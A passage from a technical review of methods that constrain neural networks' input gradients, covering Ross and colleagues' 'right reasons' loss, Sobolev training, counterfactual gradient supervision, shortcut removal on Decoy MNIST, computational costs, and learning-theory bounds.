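If the derivative is zero at x and at every rotated version of x, then h is constant along the whole curve of rotated images. For digits, h should not be constant along this curve, because rotating a 6 by half a turn makes it a 9. Simard and colleagues note that the right answer is invariant only under small distortions, so their prior is correct near the training images but not everywhere.

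The obvious alternative to training with tangent vectors is to add distorted copies of the examples to the training data. Simard and colleagues compared the two on a toy task, a function of one variable with three flat stretches. Training converged after 1,300 passes through the data with tangent vectors, compared with 8,000 with distorted copies. They attribute the slower learning to the copies' similarity to the originals.

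### Matching another function's gradient

When a reference function is available, its gradient can serve as the target. Pukdee and colleagues define C(x) as the ball of vectors within a distance τ of ∇h′(x), where h′ is a teacher model. If the trained model's gradient equals ∇h′ everywhere, the model differs from h′ only by a constant, and the labels are needed only to determine that constant. If the gradients match only to within τ, the difference between the two functions can change by up to τ per unit of distance.

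In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) trained networks to match both the values and the gradients of a target. On six of seven standard test functions, matching gradients as well as values reduced the error on new points, often by orders of magnitude, and helped most when there were few training points. The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in small bumps. With few points, its gradients reflected the nearest bump and were misleading about the overall shape. Czarnecki and colleagues also trained smaller networks to copy networks that play Atari games, and the copies were closer to the originals when training matched gradients too.

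It is easy to write target gradients by hand that no function can have everywhere. Suppose the prior is that feature 1 matters more as feature 2 grows, but that feature 2 itself never matters. The second condition means that h does not depend on feature 2, so the effect of feature 1 cannot depend on it either. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if the target gradients are not those of the target function, no smooth model can come arbitrarily close to both the target values and the target gradients over the whole domain.

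### From an example to its counterfactual

*Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) takes the gradient's target direction from pairs of examples that differ as little as possible but have different labels. For an example xi and its counterfactual xj, the penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between ∇h(xi) and xj − xi, so it is zero when the gradient points from xi towards xj. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so the prior doesn't have to specify its size.

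In the two-feature model, the counterfactual of a moon at (−1, −1) is a star in the same corner, at (1, −1). The difference between them is (2, 0). Weights of 1 and 2 give a penalty of 0.55, and weights of 3 and 0 give none. A single pair can therefore specify that shape matters and position does not.

Matching the gradient to an edit can also require too much, because the gradient must then be zero in every direction at right angles to the edit, including directions that ought to matter. For example, changing either the first or the last sentence of a film review may make it negative, but the gradient cannot point along both edits at once. Teney and colleagues justify the penalty with a first-order approximation, arguing that the original and edited examples are close together. But they define closeness by meaning, and a minimal edit in meaning may still be a large change in the model's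 input, which in their experiments consisted of features from pretrained networks.

A model trained only on original reviews correctly classified 55.3% of reviews that crowdworkers had edited to reverse the sentiment. Adding edited reviews to the training data raised accuracy to 88.7%, and adding the gradient penalty raised it to 91.2%. Replacing the true pairs with random ones lowered accuracy to 52.0%, about chance, which suggests that the penalty's gain came from the content of the prior.

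### Smooth and sparse attributions

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, argue that people often can't say which features should matter, but can say how the attributions should relate to one another. With φi for the attribution of feature i at one input, and φ̄i for its average size over the dataset, their three priors are:

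- Smoothness: neighbouring pixels should have similar attributions, so the penalty is the sum of |φi − φj| over neighbouring pixels.
- Similarity on a graph: related genes should have similar attributions, so the penalty is the sum of Wij(φ̄i − φ̄j)², where Wij is the strength of the link between genes i and j.
- Sparsity: a few features should have most of the attribution, so training rewards a high Gini coefficient of the φ̄i, a measure of inequality.

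Nobody would want the first two priors to hold perfectly. If all the pixels of an image always had the same gradient, the model could respond only to the image's total brightness. These priors are preferences to balance against accuracy, which can fall considerably. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the smoothness prior made a network more resistant to noise but cut its accuracy from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty kept accuracy within one percentage point and made the network modestly more resistant.

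Erion and colleagues applied the priors to expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. The graph prior clearly improved their predictions of how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, but the same penalty on plain input gradients did not significantly help. A randomised gene graph did not help either.

### Where priors come from

Experts can supply knowledge that the data lack, such as the danger of asthma to a pneumonia patient who receives no special care. But their time is scarce and their annotations are rough. Teney and colleagues used maps of where people looked when answering questions about photographs, but these maps existed for only about 7% of the training questions. Ross and colleagues penalise masked features softly instead of deleting them, because even masks made by people may be imprecise.

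Pukdee and colleagues suggest finding background pixels with a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in an image and can produce masks for any number of unlabelled photographs. Some of the outlines will be wrong, and the masks don't show whether the background is relevant to the task. For a model that identifies habitats, the background may matter most.

Keyword rules for text are easy to write. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a rule that the word "delicious" in a restaurant review indicates a positive opinion. They turned such rules into approximate gradients for training, and their method beat the alternatives in most of the settings they tried, although the gradients were noisy. A rule like this fails on "hardly delicious", and it covers only the words that someone thought of.

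Physical theory can give exact derivatives, within its limits. The ideal gas law fixes how fast pressure rises with temperature in a closed container, but real gases depart from it as they approach condensation. A teacher network can give a gradient at any input, but some of these gradients may reflect shortcuts the teacher has learned, and a student that matches them perfectly will learn the same shortcuts.

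Some methods use no outside knowledge. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) argues that most datasets come with labels only. During training, its method replaces the features with the smallest gradients and requires the prediction to stay similar. This gives cleaner explanations, but the method judges relevance by the model's current gradients, so a shortcut with a large gradient stays. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2020) builds on the observation that networks resistant to adversarial changes tend to have gradients that resemble the image, and trains for that resemblance directly. This made the networks' explanations much harder to manipulate. But the background is also part of the image, so training for resemblance gives the network no reason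 to ignore it.

### Every input, the average input and the annotated inputs

The implications in the table require the constraint to hold at every input in the domain. Pukdee and colleagues also define a weaker constraint, which a model satisfies if the average of a penalty φ(h, x) over the data distribution is at most τ. The penalty is zero whenever the gradient at x is permitted. (This φ is unrelated to the attributions above.)

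Models with the same average φ can behave very differently. Suppose φ is the square of a gradient entry that should be zero. If φ averages 0.01, the entry could be 0.1 at every input, meaning the model always uses the forbidden feature slightly. It could also be 1 at one input in a hundred and zero at the rest, meaning the model uses the feature heavily but rarely. The average also gives no weight to inputs that never occur in the distribution. If the training distribution has no stars in the corners where moons appear, a model can meet the requirement perfectly whatever its gradients are on such inputs.

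The weakest requirement is that gradients match the prior only at annotated inputs. This may constrain a network very little. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of points, some network with ordinary piecewise linear units has exactly the chosen values and gradients at all of them. Even the contradictory prior about features 1 and 2 can therefore hold at a million annotated inputs. A linear model, by contrast, has the same gradient everywhere, so annotating one input constrains its gradient at every input. The effect of the annotations thus depends on the hypothesis class, the set of functions among which training chooses, and on which of those functions training tends to find.

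Ross and colleagues tested this on small coloured images that two rules classified equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Their network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners made it learn the top-row rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch contained annotated images, 50 were enough.

The form of the prior also determines which inputs it can be checked on. A sign or a range is known in advance for every input, so it can be checked on unlabelled data, whereas a hand-drawn mask can be checked only on the inputs for which someone drew one. Pukdee and colleagues point out that if the permitted sets at different inputs are unrelated, it is unclear what satisfying the constraint at a new input would mean.

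## How the requirement is built into training

Ross and colleagues turn masks into a term of the training loss. Let xnd be feature d of training example n, And the mask entry for that feature, and ŷnk the probability that the model gives to class k. The label ynk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and θ stands for the model's parameters. Training minimises

Σn,k −ynk log ŷnk + λ1 Σn,d (And · ∂/∂xnd Σk log ŷnk)² + λ2 Σi θi²

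### The terms of the loss

The sum of −ynk log ŷnk is the cross-entropy, the same loss as in the star-and-moon model but for any number of classes.

The sum weighted by λ1 is the gradient penalty, which Ross and colleagues label "right reasons". For each example, it takes the input gradient of the log-probabilities, multiplies each entry by the mask, which removes features with a mask of 0, and squares the result. Squaring penalises positive and negative slopes equally, so the penalty pushes entries with a mask of 1 towards zero. An unannotated example has a mask of zeros and adds nothing to the penalty, so people can annotate any fraction of a dataset.

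The sum weighted by λ2 is weight decay, a standard term that discourages large parameters and is unrelated to the prior. Ross and colleagues kept λ2 at 0.0001 throughout.

The penalty applies to the gradient of log-probabilities because this worked better in practice than penalising the gradient of probabilities. A likely reason is saturation, where the gradient of a probability p shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With two classes, the sum of the log-probabilities is log p + log(1 − p), and for the star-and-moon model its input gradient is (1 − 2p) · (w1, w2). For the clear star at (5, 5), with weights 1 and 2, a penalty on the gradient of p is close to zero. The position entry in the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is about −2, which gives a penalty of about 4.

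Ross and colleagues also tried using only the log-probability of the predicted class. The results were similar but slightly less stable, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary. Summing the log-probabilities over all classes before differentiating saves time because it needs only one gradient per example instead of one per class. With two classes, however, the gradient of the sum is zero where they are equally likely, because it is proportional to 1 − 2p, so the penalty has no effect there.

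Double backpropagation instead penalises the gradient of the loss, which makes it less suitable for removing a shortcut. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply gradient penalties to a network's internal activations, but much of their analysis carries over to inputs. They point out that for a linear model with a squared loss, the gradient of the loss vanishes whenever the model fits the data exactly, even if it relies only on the shortcut.

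### Differentiating a gradient

The penalty contains derivatives with respect to the inputs. Reducing it during training requires differentiating again, this time with respect to the parameters.

A network with a single hidden unit is small enough to do this by hand. Let

h(x) = a · max(0, u1·x1 + u2·x2 + c)

The function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unit is on when its sum is positive, and the input gradient of h is then (a·u1, a·u2). If the prior is that x2 should not matter, the penalty is (a·u2)². Its derivatives are 2a·u2² with respect to a, 2a²·u2 with respect to u2, and zero with respect to u1 and c.

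Suppose a is 2 and both u1 and u2 are 1. The input gradient is (2, 2), the penalty is 4, and its derivatives are 4 for a and 8 for u2. A training step that subtracts 0.05 times each derivative changes a to 1.8 and u2 to 0.6, which makes the input gradient (1.8, 1.08). The step nearly halves the sensitivity to x2, but it also slightly lowers the sensitivity to x1, because both features act through a. Training on the cross-entropy has to restore the lost sensitivity to x1.

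The same example shows why the method works for ReLU networks. Training changes the parameters, and the input gradient depends on a and u2, even though its derivative with respect to x is zero wherever the unit is on. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) shows that this holds for ReLU networks of any depth. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. Inside a region, the input gradient stays the same as x moves but changes with the weights of every layer.

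A penalty on the input gradient of a linear output does not train the offsets, such as c. The penalty in the loss of Ross and colleagues does, because it uses the gradient of a log-probability, which depends on the probabilities and therefore on the offsets.

ReLU units cause two difficulties. A unit that is off at an input contributes nothing to the gradient there, so a penalty at that input has no effect on the unit, even if it makes the model rely on the shortcut a short distance away. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) addresses this kind of gap by penalising the largest masked gradient in a region around each input. The penalty can also jump during training, when a change in the weights switches a unit on or off at a training input. Etmann argues that these jumps do little harm in practice. Training averages the penalty over a batch, which makes jumps more frequent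 but each one smaller, so the average is smoother than the penalty at a single input.

For a full network, software carries out the calculation in four passes:

1. A forward pass computes the output of each layer, ending with the prediction.
2. A backward pass runs from the prediction to the input and yields the input gradient, from which the software computes the penalty.
3. Another pass retraces the backward pass in the opposite direction, from the input gradient to the prediction.
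4. A last pass retraces the forward pass from the prediction to the input. Together with the previous pass, it gives the derivative of the penalty with respect to every parameter.

Etmann describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, made by joining the first two passes end to end. Training needs only the product of the table of second derivatives with the masked gradient, and the passes compute that product without writing out the full table. The network that Ross and colleagues used for handwritten digits has 41,090 parameters and 784 input pixels, so the table for one output and one image would have about 32 million entries.

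### What the second derivative costs

Etmann counts how often each method has to apply a layer's linear map, forwards or in reverse, since this takes most of the time in most networks. For a network with D layers, ordinary training takes 2D − 1 such operations. A penalty on the input gradient of an output raises this to 5D − 2 in general, or about 2.5 times as many in deep networks. A penalty on the input gradient of the loss takes 4D − 1, because ordinary training already computes most of that gradient. ReLU networks also need only 4D − 1 if the penalty applies to an output before the softmax, the function that turns outputs into probabilities, because the last of the four passes is then unnecessary.

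Penalising each class separately would take much more computation. With three layers and ten classes, the number of operations rises from 13 to 85, although Etmann gives a method for ReLU networks that saves about a third.

The 2.5-fold slowdown that Pukdee and colleagues measured compares the penalty alone with the ordinary loss. It is close to the 2.3-fold increase that Etmann's count predicts for their two-layer networks (7 operations against 3). A training step that computes both gradients separately would take about 3.5 times as long as an ordinary step.

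Fel and colleagues note that forward-mode differentiation gives the derivative along one chosen direction in the same pass as the prediction, which avoids the second backward pass. This suits a prior about a single direction, such as "x2 should not matter". A mask over many pixels would need a separate derivative for every pixel, so the usual backward pass takes less computation there.

### A linear model with a noisy core feature

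In the star-and-moon example, a model that ignored position fitted the training images as well as any other model, so the penalty did not reduce training accuracy. But shortcuts often predict the training labels better than the intended feature does, and then the penalty conflicts with the rest of the loss.

Suppose the target is a number s with mean 0 and variance 1. The core feature x1 is s plus independent noise of variance 0.25. The shortcut x2 is exactly equal to s in the training data. A linear model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, so its input gradient is (w1, w2) everywhere. With a penalty of weight λ on the gradient entry for x2, the expected loss is

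(1 − w1 − w2)² + 0.25·w1² + λ·w2²

The squared bracket is the error from multiplying s by w1 + w2 instead of 1, and 0.25·w1² is the noise that the model takes over from x1. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

w1 = 4λ / (5λ + 1) and w2 = 1 / (5λ + 1)

If x2 becomes independent noise with variance 1 once the model is in use, the expected squared error becomes (1 − w1)² + 0.25·w1² + w2².

| λ | w1 | w2 | Error on data like the training data | Error when x2 is noise |
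|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.667 | 0.022 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.784 | 0.020 | 0.192 | 0.201 |
| Very large | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without a penalty, the model copies x2 and ignores x1. It makes no errors on data like the training data, but when x2 no longer matches the target, it does worse than a model that always predicts zero, which has an error of 1. A penalty weight λ of 1 removes most of the damage. As λ grows, the errors on both kinds of data approach 0.2, the lowest error a linear model can reach from x1 alone. The weight on x1 stops at 0.8 instead of 1 because a larger weight would add more error from the noise in x1 than it would remove.

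The model still relies somewhat on the shortcut at every finite λ. If x1 had no noise, the model with weights 1 and 0 would fit the training data perfectly, and any positive λ, however small, would select it. Fel and colleagues prove more generally that if some linear model satisfies the constraint and also has the lowest possible training loss, every positive penalty weight selects exactly the models that do both. The strength of the penalty therefore matters when obeying the prior makes the model fit the training data worse.

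In this example, adding random noise of variance λ to x2 during training gives the same expected loss as using the penalty. Fel and colleagues derive this from a 1995 result by Christopher Bishop on training with noisy inputs. A model trained on a noisy x2 learns to rely on it less, and the gradient penalty has exactly the same effect for a linear model with squared error. The two methods can differ for other models and losses.

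### Choosing the penalty weight

Researchers normally choose a setting such as λ1 by trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data, which they hold back from training. This fails here because validation data from the same source contain the same shortcut. The validation error therefore follows the table's fourth column and rises with every increase in λ, so this method would select no penalty.

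Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ1 without using validation accuracy, by increasing it until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty are about the same size. They reason that a penalty of this size can push training away from solutions that fit the labels but violate the mask, without making the labels irrelevant. When they varied λ1, test accuracy was highest where the two terms had similar sizes at the start of training, though being off by a factor of ten made little difference. They set λ1 to 1,000 in most of their experiments.

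If the value is too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the model does no better than guessing. Ross also describes gradient penalties behaving pathologically in this range on a simple two-dimensional problem, where training exploited areas near the edges of the data. The linear example doesn't have this problem because training can remove w2 without affecting w1, whereas the features in a neural network share weights.

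The rule is only a rough guide, because the sizes of the terms depend on the initial weights and on when one measures them. In the linear example with initial weights of 0.1 each, the prediction error is 0.64 and w2² is 0.01, so the terms match when λ is about 64, which is large enough to remove almost all reliance on the shortcut. With initial weights of 0.5 each, they match when λ is 0.25, which leaves an error of 0.56 when x2 turns into noise. Comparing the terms at the end of training instead gives a λ of 0.2 and raises that error to 0.65. If one can collect a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, it would be a better basis for choosing λ.

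### Experiments with known shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on datasets they built so that more than one rule fitted the training data. All the experiments used a ReLU network with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units.

Toy Colors is a dataset of 5 × 5 images in which each pixel has one of four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all have the same colour (the corner rule) and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours (the top-row rule). Images in the other class satisfy neither rule.

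When Ross and colleagues masked the corners, the network's switch to the top-row rule was gradual, and for a wide range of penalty weights and numbers of annotated images it learned a mixture of both rules. Fifty annotated images were enough when every batch included some, but about 1,000 were necessary otherwise. The batch size of 256 helps to explain this difference. If 50 of about 20,000 images have masks, a random batch contains 0.64 of them on average, and about half the batches contain none and so apply no gradient penalty.

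The masks could also replace labelled examples. When Ross and colleagues masked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Masking only the corners instead lowered accuracy until there were enough training images. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, since four corners can match in only 4 ways but three pixels can have different colours in 24 ways. A prior that rules out the easier rule can therefore increase the data a model needs, even when an equally accurate rule remains.

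Iris-Cancer, the dataset that joins flower measurements to tumour measurements, has 100 rows. Each of the two flower species is always paired with its own tumour class, so either group of measurements can predict the label. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the test rows lacked the flower measurements, averaged over 350 random divisions into training and test data. With a mask on the flower measurements, accuracy was almost exactly the same whether or not the test rows included them.

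Decoy MNIST is the largest of these tests. Its grey squares measure 4 × 4 pixels. Their brightness is 255 − 25y in the training images, where y is the digit, and random in the test images. The ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. On the original digits without squares, the same network reached 98% and 96%. A mask over the squares restored test accuracy to 96%.

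The result on Decoy MNIST is good evidence that the network's behaviour changed, because accuracy on images with random squares does not depend on any explanation method. But the conditions were favourable, since the researchers knew what the shortcut was, they had an exact mask of its location in every training image, and the digits were easy to classify. The uncorrected network also did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, so it had learned a good deal about the digits' shapes.

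### Finding other rules without a mask

Often nobody knows in advance which features are shortcuts. For this case Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called find-another-explanation, which builds masks from the model's own gradients:

1. Train a model without a mask.
2. Compute its input gradient at every training example, and mask each feature whose entry is at least a fraction c of the largest entry for that example.
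3. Train a new model with this mask, so that it has to avoid the features on which the previous model relied most.
4. Add the new model's largest gradient entries to the mask and repeat. Stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

Ross and colleagues often set c to 0.67, which masked between 2% and 5% of the entries each time. The procedure produces several models that fit the training data for different reasons, and an expert then chooses among them. Ross and colleagues also suggest asking experts to label or review the examples on which the models disagree.

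On Toy Colors, the procedure found the corner rule and then the top-row rule. The next model could use neither, and its accuracy was no better than guessing. On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models were less accurate on the training data but more accurate on test data without those measurements. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the baseline accuracy, but by the last repetition some models had gone back to using the squares. On the newsgroup posts, the important words changed from model to model and mostly remained plausible, while test accuracy was unstable.

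An expert has to choose between the resulting models by recognising the better explanation, which is easier when the features describe flowers and tumours than when they are individual pixels. Accuracy on data like the training data cannot guide this choice, for the same reason that it cannot be used to set λ1. On Iris-Cancer, it would favour the first model, which relied on the shortcut.

The procedure can also fail to find the alternatives. Ross gives the example of two classes in a plane, one with both coordinates positive and the other with both negative. Either coordinate is enough to separate them, but a network tends to learn a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both entries of its gradient are large everywhere, so the mask covers both features after one round, and nothing pushes later models toward one feature over the other. In the star-and-moon model, weights of 1 and 2 would mask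 position alone, since 1 is less than 0.67 times 2, while weights of 1.5 and 1.5 would mask both features.

Ross's solution is to train the models together and penalise the similarity of their gradients. For gradients v and w, the penalty is

(v · w)² / ((v · v)(w · w) + 0.000001)

The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients, with a small number added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. It is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. In Ross's example, training with this penalty produced two models that each used a different coordinate.

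Whether the penalty makes the two models use different coordinates also depends on the data. Ross's classes fill two opposite quarters of the plane, so a linear model separates them perfectly only if neither weight is negative. Two such models have gradients at right angles only if each uses a different coordinate. In the star-and-moon training images, x1 always equals x2, so gradients at right angles don't guarantee this. For example, models with weights (1, 2) and (2, −1) have gradients at right angles and classify every training image correctly, but both use position.

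### Hard constraints and alternating projection

Besides the soft penalty, Pukdee and colleagues consider a hard constraint, in which training minimises the average loss on labelled examples subject to

(1/k) Σj φ(h, x′j) ≤ τ

The hard version requires the average violation φ to be at most τ, where the average is taken over the annotated inputs x′1 to x′k instead of the whole data distribution. The soft version adds λ times the same average to the loss. An advantage of the hard version is that τ directly sets how much violation is acceptable. In the soft version, λ sets only how heavily violations are penalized, and how much violation remains for a given λ depends on the data and the model.

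In the linear example, the penalty and the limit are equivalent except at τ = 0, which no finite λ matches. If φ is w2², for instance, a penalty weight of 1 gives w2 = 1/6, the same model as a limit of 1/36. In neural networks this equivalence can fail because the loss is no longer a bowl with one lowest point, and Pukdee and colleagues note that penalised training does not in general solve the constrained problem. Solving that problem directly is harder and may require repeated training to compare different values of τ. Pukdee and colleagues also consider τ = 0 too strict when the annotations contain errors.

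They propose a different algorithm, which separates satisfying the constraint from fitting the labels. It uses labelled examples, inputs with annotations, and a larger set of inputs with neither, which are usually cheap to collect. It starts from a model h that training has fitted to the labels in the ordinary way, and then repeats two steps:

1. Projection: train a second model f to give predictions close to those of h on the unlabelled inputs, while penalising it for violating the constraint on the annotated inputs. The penalty is λ · max(0, average φ − τ), so it disappears once the average violation is within the limit.
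2. Refitting: train a new h to fit the labels and also to match the predictions of f on the unlabelled inputs.

Pukdee and colleagues call f the teacher and h the student. Without a constraint, f would copy h, and the method would reduce to self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data.

One benefit is speed, because only the projection step needs second derivatives, which are slow to compute. That step can therefore use fewer training steps than the refitting step, or a different learning rate. The teacher can also be smaller than the student. When the target was a network with 100 hidden units, teachers with 6 or 8 hidden units performed about as well as larger ones, but teachers with 2 or 4 did much worse. More repetitions generally helped, while the choice of τ made little difference.

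The algorithm works less well if using the shortcut fits the labels better. In the linear example, ordinary training gives a student with weights (0, 1), which fits the labels perfectly. Suppose the unlabelled data also contain the shortcut, and the projection step enforces w2 = 0 exactly. The closest permitted teacher then has weights (0.8, 0). The refitting step weights the labels and the teacher equally, so the new student is halfway between (0, 1) and (0.8, 0), at (0.4, 0.5). Projecting this student gives the same teacher again, so further repetitions change nothing. When x2 turns into noise, the student's error is 0.65, while the teacher's is 0.2, the same as under a hard constraint.

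Pukdee and colleagues' algorithm is based on minimising a weighted sum of the student's error on the labels and its distance from the nearest permitted model. They state that the solution of the constrained problem also minimises this sum. This is true if that solution also has the lowest possible error on the training distribution, but it is false in the linear example. With equal weights, the sum is 0.1 for the constrained solution (0.8, 0) and only 0.05 for the student (0.4, 0.5), which still relies on the shortcut.

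This conflict did not arise in the experiments with exact gradients, where the target function satisfied the constraint and so the same model could fit both the labels and the prior. The algorithm is better suited to such cases, where labels are scarce but not misleading. If a shortcut predicts the labels, it would be safer to use the teacher as the final model, or to penalise the student's gradients as well.

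## When a gradient constraint reduces the data needed

A gradient constraint can reduce the number of labelled examples needed because it rules out functions that would otherwise have to be ruled out using labels. Pukdee and colleagues proved theorems about how much a constraint helps. Their theory assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so it covers scarce labels but not shortcuts that predict the labels in training and fail at test time.

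### How well a class of models can fit noise

If a hypothesis class is so flexible that some model in it fits any set of labels, a good fit to a small training set is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility. Take n random inputs x1 to xn and give each one a random sign si, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity of a class H is

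Rn(H) = average of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σi si · h(xi) ]

where the average is over the signs and the inputs. It is large if, for most random signs, some model in H has outputs that match them.

For linear models w · x whose weight vector has length at most B, the w that best matches the signs si points along v = Σi si·xi. The complexity is therefore B/n times the average length of v. If the average squared length of an input is C², the complexity is at most BC/√n.

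A mask reduces C because the weights on masked features are zero, so only the unmasked part of each input counts. If 100 features have the same average square and a mask covers 75 of them, C halves, and a quarter as many examples give the same complexity. But masks for shortcuts are often much smaller. In Decoy MNIST, the four corners that can hold a square contain 64 of the 784 pixels, and masking that share of equally varying pixels lowers the complexity of a linear model by only 4%. A smaller hypothesis class can therefore hardly explain how much the masks raised test accuracy on Decoy MNIST.

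### Satisfying a constraint on average

Pukdee and colleagues use the term surrogate loss for a penalty φ(h, x) that is zero whenever the gradient at x lies in the permitted set C(x). The simplest choice is 1 if the gradient lies outside C(x) and 0 otherwise. (The paper's example prints these two values the wrong way round.) With this choice, the average of φ over the data distribution is the share of inputs at which the model breaks the constraint.

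H(τ) below stands for the models in H whose average violation is at most τ. Training cannot compute that average, because it has only k annotated inputs. For a φ between 0 and 1, Pukdee and colleagues show that with high probability the average over the annotated inputs is within

ε = 2Rk(G) + √(ln(4/δ) / (2k))

of the true average for every model in H at once. G is the set of functions φ(h, ·), one for each model, and δ is the accepted chance of failure.

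They call a class of models learnable with respect to φ if some finite number of annotated inputs is enough to find a model whose average violation is close to the lowest in the class. This number may depend on how close the model must come and how certain the result must be, but the same number must be enough for every distribution of inputs.

The second part of ε sets a minimum number of annotations. With δ = 0.05, this part is 0.33 for 20 annotated inputs and 0.12 for 150. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 220 annotated inputs, even if G is so simple that the first part vanishes.

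### The bound on test error

Suppose training picks the model h with the fewest errors on n labelled examples, among those whose average violation on the annotated inputs is at most τ. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err(h) ≤ err(best model in H(τ − ε)) + 2Rn(H(τ + ε)) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / (2n))

where err is the error rate on new data. The bound for ordinary training has the same form, but with the whole of H in the first two terms and 2 in place of 4 in the logarithm.

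The proof adapts a theory of semi-supervised learning by Maria-Florina Balcan and Avrim Blum. Every model that passes the check on the annotated inputs lies in H(τ + ε), so only the complexity of that smaller class matters. Every model in H(τ − ε) passes, so training could have picked any of them, and the model it picks fits the labels at least as well as the best one.

A constraint can do harm through the first term. If the prior is wrong, the permitted class may contain no good model, and more labels cannot fix that. In statistical terms, the constraint trades variance for bias. It makes the result depend less on which examples were sampled, but it may pull every result away from the truth. A larger τ lowers the bias but reduces variance less.

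The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample of labels, and no constraint affects it. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, it is 0.094. A constraint that cuts the complexity tenfold therefore cuts the whole bound by a smaller factor.

An average violation cannot be negative, so if τ is smaller than ε, H(τ − ε) is empty and the bound is useless. This always happens when τ = 0, as in most of the paper's experiments. A separate theorem covers the case where some model in H makes no errors and never violates the constraint. If training finds a model with no errors on the labeled examples and no violations on the annotated inputs, its error rate is at most Rn(H(ε)) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where ε also uses ln(2/δ) instead of ln(4/δ).

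As the number of labels n grows, the complexity of both the full and the restricted class goes to zero, so the restricted class loses its advantage, but any bias from the constraint remains. Pukdee and colleagues define the "goodness" of a constraint as the reduction in complexity minus the increase in the lowest achievable error. If the constraint excludes the best model, its goodness becomes negative once there are enough labels.

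Removing a useful shortcut raises err(h), the error on data like the training data. This happens, for instance, in the linear model with a noisy core feature. Removing the shortcut helps only on data where it no longer predicts the label, and err(h) does not include such data.

The bound is also only an upper limit on the error, so lowering it need not lower the error. When Ross and colleagues masked the corners in Toy Colors, this shrank the class of allowed functions without excluding the top-row rule, yet the network needed more training images. Rademacher complexity doesn't account for training finding some functions in a class much more easily than others.

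### Linear models

For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues assume that the inputs are spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions and that the prior is a reference weight vector w′. The surrogate loss is the angle between w and w′, so the constraint fixes the direction of the gradient to within τ and leaves its length free. The complexity, which is at most B/√n without the constraint, is then at most

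(B/√n) · (p·sin τ + (1 − p)/2), where p = erf(√d·sin τ / √2)

The function erf(z/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within z of zero.

The formula follows from how closely a permitted w can align with the random vector v. Let θ be the angle between v and w′. If θ is at most τ, w can point along v, and the constraint doesn't reduce the fit. For larger angles, the best permitted w lies at angle τ from w′, toward v, which multiplies the fit by cos(θ − τ). If θ is greater than 90° + τ, no permitted w gives a fit above zero.

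In high dimensions, a random vector v is almost always nearly at right angles to w′, so cos(θ − τ) is close to sin τ. The number p approximates the probability that v is within τ of a right angle to w′. Otherwise, v is equally likely to lean clearly towards w′ or clearly away from it. The bound uses a factor of 1 when v leans towards w′ and 0 when it leans away, which gives the (1 − p)/2 term.

The table compares the factor from the bound with the exact factor, which follows from another formula in the same paper. Complexity is proportional to 1/√n, so the square of the factor is the fraction of the labels needed with the constraint to reach the same complexity as without it.

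| Dimensions d | Angle τ (radians) | Factor in the bound | Exact factor | Share of labels, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 1/30 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 1/86 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1/100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.045 | 1/490 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.011 | 1/8,500 |

With 100 dimensions, tightening the angle τ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the factor in the bound, even though the class becomes smaller. As τ goes to zero, the bound's factor tends to one half in any fixed number of dimensions. This is an artefact of counting every vector within 90 degrees of w′ as a perfect fit. In the same limit, the exact factor for 100 dimensions falls to 0.04.

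Pukdee and colleagues note that if τ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the complexity falls as fast as 1/n. That holds only while sin τ is the main part of the factor. The last term of the error bound still falls as 1/√n, so the whole bound falls no faster than that.

How much the constraint helps also depends on where the data lie. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular to w′, they provide little information about the weights along w′, so many models remain possible and the constraint rules out most of them. If the inputs all lie along w′ or its opposite, v does too, and the factor averages one half. The constraint then determines only which way the model should point, which a few labels would also determine.

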